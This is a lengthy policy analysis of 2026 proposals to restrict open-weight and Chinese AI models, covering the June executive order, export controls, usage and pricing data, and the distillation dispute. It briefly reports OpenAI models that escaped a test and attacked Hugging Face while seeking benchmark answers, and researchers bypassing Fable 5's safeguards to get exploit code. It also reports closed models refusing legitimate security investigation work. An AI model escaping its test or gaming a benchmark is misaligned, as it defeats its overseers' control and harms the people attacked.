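Press reports mentioned a $1 million fine for Hawley's bill. With a penalty that size, a model that earns the host $500,000 a year is worth keeping unless q exceeds 50%, but for a model that earns $5,000 the threshold is only 0.5%. Old and specialised models often have few users, so hosts may remove them first under a vague law, even though they may be the least dangerous.

The best documented case of a company going beyond an order involves closed models. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed with an official that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the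 order did not cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Fortune (2026), the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5.

Anthropic was following a direct order, whereas a company dropping an open-weight model would be guessing what a law requires. But the case shows how a restriction on some users can extend to everyone when the company can't tell which users it covers. A host that serves an open-weight model to anonymous customers would have the same problem. Someone who publishes weights on a public website can't solve it, because they can't check who has a copy.

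Most other claims about this effect are predictions. The AI Alliance expected compliance costs to discourage companies from publishing models. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed by Xu and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, warned that limiting open source because of China would have a chilling effect on education, innovation and competition. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. This advice suggests that careful companies would spend money on compliance, but not that they would drop lawful models.

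Threats alone did not drive everyone away from Chinese models, however. Washington spent much of 2026 threatening Chinese developers with sanctions. Yet Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times. An American government website was using a model from Alibaba in September. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and its figures can't show what a cautious bank or university has decided.

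Lawmakers can reduce the problem by listing the covered models or by having officials rule quickly, on request, on whether a model is covered. They could also protect hosts that relied on such a ruling in good faith, which would bring q close to zero for harmless models.

### When country of origin stands in for danger

Most countries can't test every model, so officials look for something easier to check, such as country of origin. Origin becomes harder to judge once people start modifying and hosting models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments, wrote about the proposals for the Atlantic Council. He asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

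Anysphere's coding model is already one such case, and Airbnb's customer service agent, which runs partly on Alibaba's Qwen, is another. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers, to keep its data separate. In the autumn of 2026, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a plan to make companies like Airbnb disclose such use on their websites. The Hindustan Times described it as a way to "name and shame" users of Chinese models without banning anything. The plan would apply to any use of the models, from attacking networks to answering questions about refunds.

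The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed that a model's country of origin can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model run on its own systems, because the hosted models it tried first had blocked the work. A strict ban on Chinese models could have deprived Hugging Face of that tool, and would not have covered the OpenAI models that attacked it.

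An origin rule also doesn't cover American open-weight models such as Reflection AI's Beam. If an American and a Chinese model can help a criminal equally well, a law that removes only the Chinese one won't reduce the danger much.

A rule about origin can be meant to prevent dependence as well as misuse. Some American officials fear that businesses will come to rely on Chinese AI, and cheap models that perform well enough might cause this. To these officials, a restriction on lagging models isn't too broad, because a customer service agent can create dependence just as easily as a frontier model can. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also argues that risks remain when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

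Whether a ban based on a model's country of origin covers too much depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to prevent cyberattacks, they should restrict models based on hacking ability. If they want to prevent dependence on China, origin is a reasonable criterion, but they should justify the ban by the risks of that dependence, not by what the most dangerous models can do. Supporters of these bans often mix the two purposes and use evidence about one powerful model to justify restricting hundreds of weak ones.

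The available legal powers make the mismatch worse. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that putting a company on the Entity List restricts exports to it but doesn't stop an American from downloading its public models. Such measures work best against services and transactions, so they would mostly affect hosts and their business customers, and would hardly affect a criminal with a downloaded copy.

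### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Many open-source advocates worry less about any current rule than about what officials will do with it later. Their main example is a voluntary American programme that turned, within weeks, into something close to a licensing system for closed models.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the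 section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Trump's AI executive order was milder than its drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier version had asked for 90 days rather than 30, and that another, unsigned draft would have made participation mandatory. These changes are evidence against the view that government powers over AI only ever grow.

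Later events support the advocates better. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the restrictions. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

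Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. It reports that Kimi K2.7, a lagging model from Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its models back on sale. But if the result is right, what the Amazon researchers found added almost no risk. A government that applied the same standard to every model would have had to restrict Kimi K2.7 and much weaker models too.

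The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company could treat the programme as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, reaches a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

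### Will these powers reach open-weight models?

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models would be next. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, probably within six months. His argument has several steps:

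- The government has started to review closed models and to delay their release.
- An open-weight model will soon reach the level of Mythos, and the government's tests will flag it.
- Officials will find it hard to give up a habit that they formed out of fear.
- Closed developers can secure their models and lobby effectively, while open-weight models have no large company to defend them. The threshold for review will therefore rise more slowly for open-weight models.

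The scenario in Lambert's last point would turn a frontier rule into a rule against models behind the frontier. If the threshold for closed models rose with the frontier but the threshold for open-weight models did not, the government would eventually block open-weight models for abilities that millions of people already used through closed ones.

The philosopher's complaint about slippery slopes is that people jump from a first step to a terrible outcome without explaining how one leads to the other. Lambert does explain it, so his argument isn't a fallacy in that sense. It can still be improbable. If each of three further steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all three is

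0.7^3 ≈ 0.34

He would also have to show that the June measures make a ban more likely. An open-weight model with Mythos's abilities might alarm any government, even without a precedent.

The evidence so far is mixed. The first step clearly happened. The second happened at least in part in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits. But *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported that the White House told AI companies on 4 August that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models. When Reuters wrote about the disclosure plan that autumn, American officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. The government has passed up the opportunity Lambert described, but his six months run until January 2027, so his forecast could still come true.

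Jeremy Howard, the co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, predicted that restrictions would expand further. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that governments could enforce limits on training only by monitoring personal computers, because people could train large models together on linked gaming machines. MIRI's draft treaty partly supports his prediction, since it would require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. But it would not cover ordinary home computers, and nobody has yet trained a frontier model on a network of them. Howard's argument is stronger than a general distrust of officials because it is based on what enforcement requires. It applies to limits on training, but much less to a rule about publishing weights.

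### Which safeguards would help

A written promise not to go further does little to restrain officials who can use another law. Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the promise.

Conner's proposals are better suited to this problem. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. These limits would apply whichever law the administration used, and they would protect open-weight models too. Anthropic also says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based in statute.

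A sunset clause, which ends a restriction on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, would address both outdated thresholds and powers that officials are reluctant to give up. It suits closed models best, because the government can restore a restriction that it let lapse too early. If a restriction on open weights lapsed for even a month, a developer could permanently release a dangerous model. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by scheduling the review well before the end date and letting the restriction lapse only for models that have passed a test.

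Exemptions can protect lagging models, but only if people can rely on them. The White House has not published the framework that exempts open-weight models, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Officials may still review an exempt model if its capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on American media.

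That would not necessarily be a step towards a general ban. If tests show that a particular open-weight model has become dangerous, a rule based on danger should end that model's exemption. Lambert fears that the exemption would end for all open-weight models because of one of them. As long as the criteria are secret, developers can't tell which outcome to expect.

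## What would be lost if lagging open-weight models were banned?

Open-weight models almost always trail the best closed ones, so a ban on lagging models would remove nearly all of them. Many businesses could switch to a closed service and pay somewhat more. Others would lose things a closed service can't offer, such as running a model inside their own network or studying its internals.

### Who uses open-weight models

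Open-weight models already handle most of the traffic on two platforms where programmers choose their own model. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that they produced 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed in a recent snapshot of OpenRouter. *Open Weights Is All You Need* (2026), published by the coding tool Kilo, puts their share on Kilo at 79.1% for the week of 20 July. Kilo describes itself as neutral because it neither makes nor hosts models, but it benefits from cheap models because they make its tool more attractive. Its figure may also be temporarily high, because it comes from the week after Kimi K3's launch, and Tunguz finds that use surges after each launch as developers try the new model. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

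Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and 178 other founders and companies sent a letter opposing restrictions on 22 July. According to the Atlantic Council, they cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council's article doesn't give the sample size. The signatories wanted to show that many companies would suffer, but such a survey counts a founder who uses an open-weight model for one minor feature the same as one whose whole product depends on it.

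A much higher number circulates in Washington. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, and Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* attributes a similar claim to partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. But a16z itself gives a narrower figure: 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. If half of start-ups use open-weight models and 80% of those choose Chinese ones, the share of all start-ups is

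0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

This is a rough guess because the survey and a16z's figure cover different groups. a16z also invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheap models. The trade site The State of AI reports that, "by some counts", Chinese models account for close to half of the business tokens on platforms like OpenRouter.

### What users would pay instead

The usual claim that open-weight models are far cheaper is true of some of them. Tunguz compared prices in July 2026 for a typical mix of nine input tokens to one output token:

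blended price = 0.9 × input price + 0.1 × output price

On this measure, the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. A company that had to switch to GPT-5.2 would therefore pay about 18% more per token if it had used the median model, and about ten times as much if it had used V4 Flash.

The same prices show why shares of tokens say little about money. Let p be the price of open-weight models as a fraction of the price of closed ones. With OpenRouter's traffic, their share of spending is

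0.691p / (0.691p + 0.309)

which is 66% if p is 0.85, but only 18% if p is 0.1. A platform can send most of its tokens to open-weight models while its customers spend most of their money on closed ones.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total cost, either. Stout cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson's point that customers care about the cost of completing a task. A model that is 15% cheaper per token loses its advantage if it uses 18% more tokens, but V4 Flash is so much cheaper that it would have to use ten times as many. Some users of V4 Flash could also switch to a small closed model, such as GPT-5.4 mini, and pay less than they would for GPT-5.2.

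However, closed models might become more expensive if their free competitors disappeared. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome. Replit buys a lot of AI, so it has an interest in low prices, but so do most companies a ban would affect. Estimates of a ban's cost based on today's prices are therefore probably too low.

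### When a closed service is not a substitute

Some organisations want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and open-weight models let them do so. *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* (2026), by the venture firm Emergence Capital, lists this among the firm's reasons for supporting open weights. A closed provider can promise to delete a customer's data, but the customer has to trust the promise and may have a legal duty to keep the data in-house. Only organisations with enough hardware benefit. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone take up 744 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold.

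Models that run offline on a phone or laptop have to be much smaller than frontier models. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. Models of this size are far behind the frontier, so a ban on lagging models would especially harm offline use, while a rule limited to the most capable models would not affect it.

Stout sees small local models as the only economical way to give billions of devices protection such as phishing detection. He compares them with a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model, which would cost $2.4 trillion a year for a billion devices. A closed service that charged per request could be far cheaper, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But that service would still need an internet connection, and it would receive every email it checked.

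Fine-tuning matters most to companies that compete with the closed developers. Cursor, for example, based its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. Anthropic and OpenAI could have supplied closed alternatives, but they sell rival coding products. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API also can't take the result to another provider. Cursor might have had the money to train its own model from scratch, but a small start-up would not.

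Researchers need the same model to repeat an experiment, and the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June, anyone halfway through a study of them would have had to stop. A researcher with downloaded weights could have continued and given colleagues an identical copy.

Some safety research also needs access to model weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effects of filtering dangerous text out of training data would survive an attacker's retraining, and they could do this only because they controlled the models. Closed developers could offer outsiders similar access, but they would decide who received it and which experiments to allow. A lagging model is often good enough for developing a method, and the study used models with 6.9 billion parameters, though the results may not carry over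 to the strongest models. A ban could exempt research, but other laboratories would have to qualify for the exemption before they could check the work.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-known example of an open-weight model doing what closed ones would not comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. From there they stole passwords and access keys and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion.

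The company then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent the material to closed models through their APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

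Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, where staff used it to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its network. It didn't yet know that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark.

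This shows that a lagging model can be good enough for serious defensive work. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier on AISI's cyber tests, but it still helped explain an attack that involved stronger models. Analysing an attack may be easier than carrying one out, and investigators can check a model's conclusions against the logs.

The case is weaker evidence on whether defenders need open weights in general. The closed models were probably capable of the work, so their developers could avoid the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded from the case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Either change would reduce refusals, but neither would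 have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's network.

Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. Its business is distributing open-weight models, and unlike most companies, it had the staff and hardware to run a very large one at short notice. Its claim that the analysis took hours instead of days is a comparison with the usual way of working, so it doesn't show how much worse the company would have done with another open-weight model. And since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse to handle attack code for Hugging Face, it might not refuse an attacker either.

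Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a capable model for their own machines before an attack happens. A ban would make this advice hard to follow, although a company that had already downloaded GLM-5.2 might be able to keep using it.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies and organisations published a general defence of open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 had signed by the time the expanded version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out.

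The signatories' argument about competition applies best to lagging models. They want organisations to choose the right model for each job, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A company that sorts customer emails, for example, doesn't need a frontier model. The signatories also say that open weights create competition among chipmakers, application developers and model developers.

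They also argue that open weights give customers control, because a business can keep its data in-house, adapt a model to its needs and move it to another host, so it doesn't depend on a single supplier. This is convincing for large companies with their own engineers. A small company that rents an open-weight model from a host still sends its data to someone else, but it can change hosts without changing models.

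On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The Fable 5 shutdown was one such failure. But a lagging model is by definition behind the best model an attacker could use. The first argument therefore works for tasks like Hugging Face's, where an older model was good enough, but would be weaker where the defender needed a frontier model.

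The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect for flaws. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can read source code and correct a mistake, whereas researchers have to find most of a model's flaws by experiment. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models in general, but don't mention biological weapons, where defenders may need years to catch up.

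Many signatories would gain financially from cheap models. Nvidia sells chips to run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Meta, Mistral and Reflection AI publish open-weight models, companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI host them, and Replit and Perplexity use AI in their products. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, written by an investor, says that "everyone in this fight is self-interested". AI is an expense for most companies other than the few frontier developers that sell it.

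The list also includes nonprofits such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI. But some signatories are connected to each other. The American Innovators Network, for example, launched with a16z and Y Combinator as partners, and all three signed. So the length of the list shows how widely a ban would affect businesses, but it isn't independent confirmation that the arguments are right.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed later, even though they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI's signature seems to conflict with press reports that it had joined Anthropic in pushing for curbs on Chinese models.

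### Could free models undermine frontier research?

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that open-weight models discourage the investment that makes AI progress possible. He made part of this argument in June 2026, while criticising government delays to new releases (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that its developer earns back much of that in the first few months, before other models catch up and profit margins shrink.

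A simple formula shows how this applies to open weights:

profit = m × L + r − K

Here K is the cost of training, m is the monthly profit from sales while no free model is as good, L is the length of that lead in months, and r is the total profit after the lead ends. Suppose K is $5 billion, m is $1 billion and r is $0.5 billion. With an eight-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $3.5 billion. With a four-month lead, it loses $0.5 billion and would have been better off not training the model.

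The free model that ends a developer's lead is usually a lagging one, so it can harm the developer's business without adding any dangerous ability. Catching up also costs less than inventing. If free models drive prices down too quickly, they could remove the revenue that pays for the discoveries open-weight developers later copy, and progress in open-weight models would slow too.

*Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) estimates that AI companies need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify their planned spending. Charging every adult in the United States $20 a month would bring in only $68.5 billion a year. Most of the money would have to come from businesses, which can use cheaper models for much of their work. The post expresses doubt that the companies will ever earn this much, but its figures support Ball's concern about how little financial room they have.

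In a July post republished by onusoz (2026), Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He fears that their dominance would end in "full AI communism", with the state paying for AI and providing it as public infrastructure. As evidence, he recalls that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

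Ball works for a company that would benefit from less competition from free models. But he did not call for a ban, and he wrote that he might accept the marginal risk of publishing a model like Kimi K3.

Stout replied on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market that a cheap commodity is not communism. Private companies and volunteers supply open-source software without the state taking over. Linux, a free alternative to the Windows operating system, became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business, and companies made their money from services and applications rather than the operating system. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself, because customers will keep paying for frontier models if they value them, and if they don't, the higher price wasn't worth paying.

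The contradiction is smaller than Stout suggests. Customers may gladly pay for the best model during a four-month lead, but four months may still be too short to cover the cost of training. Linux is an imperfect comparison because it grew out of many small contributions, while a frontier training run needs a huge sum up front. But Stout's point about services suggests who might pay. Nvidia, for example, can afford to give models away if that helps it sell chips.

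In *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts much of Ball's economic argument. He expects open-weight models to reduce the closed developers' profits, make it harder for them to raise money and slow the arrival of the most transformative AI. He considers this a net benefit, because society gets more time to deal with new capabilities and power is less concentrated in a few companies. Anyone who worries about rapid AI progress could therefore use Ball's argument to defend open weights. Interconnects signed the July letter.

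Investment has not collapsed so far. In *Open vs. closed models*, the asset manager Vontobel describes spending as surging while AI costs fall at an unprecedented rate, and thinks returns depend on whether demand grows faster than prices fall. If the price halves, customers have to buy more than twice as much for revenue to grow. Ball could still be right, since investors might have spent even more without free competitors.

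An American ban would also solve only part of the problem Ball describes. He points out that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market. Customers in Europe or India could keep using open-weight models whatever Congress decided. Even without open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic would still undercut each other's prices within months.

### A ban on Chinese models alone

American users would lose much less from a ban on Chinese models than from a ban on every lagging model, provided they could switch to good open-weight models from elsewhere. A hospital could still keep patient data on its own computers, and a start-up could still fine-tune a model. Published American models include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Reflection AI's Beam, and Mistral offers a European alternative. For many uses, the loss would be the difference in price and quality between the best Chinese model and the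 best permitted one, plus the work of switching.

That difference was substantial in July 2026. Lambert ranked the leading model from each of eight companies and marked two as open-weight, Kimi K3 in third place and GLM-5.2 in fifth, both of them Chinese. In a look ahead to 2026, Gradient Flow wrote that restrictive licences and smaller sizes had often held American releases back. If Reflection AI is right that Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2, American users would lose less now than in July, but they would still have fewer developers to choose from.

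Suhail Doshi, a founder and member of the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for start-ups, expected far worse, warning of "hundreds of companies that instantly die". He argued in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* that start-ups would all have to pay Anthropic instead. He overlooks American open-weight models. His warning also seems too pessimistic for companies that only rent a model. In Tunguz's data, the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi within about a year, so many developers can evidently switch. But a company like Cursor, which has put a lot of further training into a Chinese model, would have to repeat much of that work on a new one.

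The Y Combinator letter makes a better argument about competition. Its signatories call losing access a "tax on intelligence" that would fall on American start-ups while their foreign rivals could still choose from every model in the world. The disadvantage would depend on the gap between Chinese and American open-weight models, so it would shrink if American developers caught up and grow if they stopped publishing their weights.

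A ban without a research exemption would make it harder for American security researchers to study the Chinese models that worry their government. They need a Chinese model's own weights to find out whether it contains a hidden backdoor or how easily someone could retrain it for attacks, so an American model is no substitute. This research would still matter under a ban because people abroad and some criminals would go on using Chinese models.

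## Could the ban on Chinese open-weight models considered in 2026 have worked?

A ban could probably have stopped most large American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, but it would have done little to stop criminals. The Trump administration considered several versions in July 2026. By early December it had not adopted any that would stop private businesses from using the models.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

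American officials were discussing Chinese models well before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. In April the administration promised to act against Chinese companies that exploit American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. On 15 July, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported weeks of "murmurs" about a White House move and said that American labs see Chinese models as essentially stolen goods.

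Moonshot offered K3 as a paid service from the next day. It cost much less than comparable American models, though it was worse at hacking. On 20 July Axios reported that officials were reviving four ideas from 2025: the Entity List, liability for hosts, supply-chain rules and a National Security Agency advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models. Colleagues worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four. Some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left.

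Officials also had a new justification. They accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table".

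Moonshot denied the charge and credited its own innovations. The timing supports its denial on Fable 5, which had been out for only a few weeks and was offline for nearly three of them. Just Security calls the allegation technically weak and quotes Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models, but this would be hard to prove because distillers' requests look much like those of other customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that telling the two apart would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

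White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating sanctions and trade bans, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times. Just Security lists other measures that officials floated, including a declaration of national emergency, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure rules and hostile congressional hearings.

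The industry letter defending open weights came out on 24 July. Its first signatories included the security company CrowdStrike and the defence contractor Palantir, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). But they defended distillation as a widely used technique, which Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) calls surprising.

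Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as favouring open source only within a national framework, which the company had not specified. OpenAI was also reportedly lobbying privately against Chinese open models, though its co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that he had not personally discussed a ban with the administration.

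Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as planned, so it was now too late to prevent the release.

According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban. It backed off for the time being after the industry protested. Banning specific models fits the evidence on risk better than banning everything Chinese, because it would spare harmless models. But the list of banned models would go out of date quickly, as GLM-5.3's release in August showed. If officials had needed three months to investigate K3 and write an order, users would have switched to newer models before it took effect.

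### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not sign the letter. Its head, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. For that danger it doesn't matter whether the weights are open or whether American businesses use the model. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. Amodei also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thinks a ban on American businesses would not prevent them. He asks for three other measures:

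- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which can't make enough of its own, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- It should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones.

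In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He compares distillation to reading, because one model learns from another's answers much as Anthropic's models learned from books, some of them pirated.

Masnick is right that the measures would probably make future Chinese models worse. Amodei himself writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. But the measures would not amount to a ban, because American companies could keep using K3 and any developer could still distil its own models or those whose owners allow it.

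Just Security makes the more serious objection that punishing distillation by shutting the accused companies out of the American market would remove Chinese open models on the basis of unproven allegations, while Nvidia's and Mistral's would stay. In his statement, Amodei calls for "policy interventions" against distillation but does not choose a penalty. Closing accounts or withholding chips would not restrict American users, but sanctions against Moonshot would be close to the ban he rejects.

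Other critics question Anthropic's motives. The White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics also think Anthropic is poorly placed to object to copying after its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Anthropic would benefit from less competition, and Amodei concedes that a ban would have reduced competition. This is a reason to check his claims about distillation, but it doesn't weaken his argument about who would obey a ban.

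### What the US had done by early December 2026

The US government had restricted Chinese companies' access to chips but not American companies' access to Chinese models. In August the White House left published open models out of its testing framework. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that restricting Chinese models was "an access and procurement fight" that officials were negotiating separately.

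On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List to protect American investment in frontier models. By mid-October it had added none over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Meanwhile, Anthropic had stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company claims that this cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences made government intervention less urgent.

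On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes the department as saying it aims to stop these companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in other countries. The rule followed a New York Times report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplied.

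A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, so this was the closest the government came to blacklisting an open-weight developer. But the dispute was about chip diversion, which Alibaba denies, and the listing did not stop anyone from using Qwen.

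Congress was also concentrating on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include three such measures. They would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require ways of tracking exported chips and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

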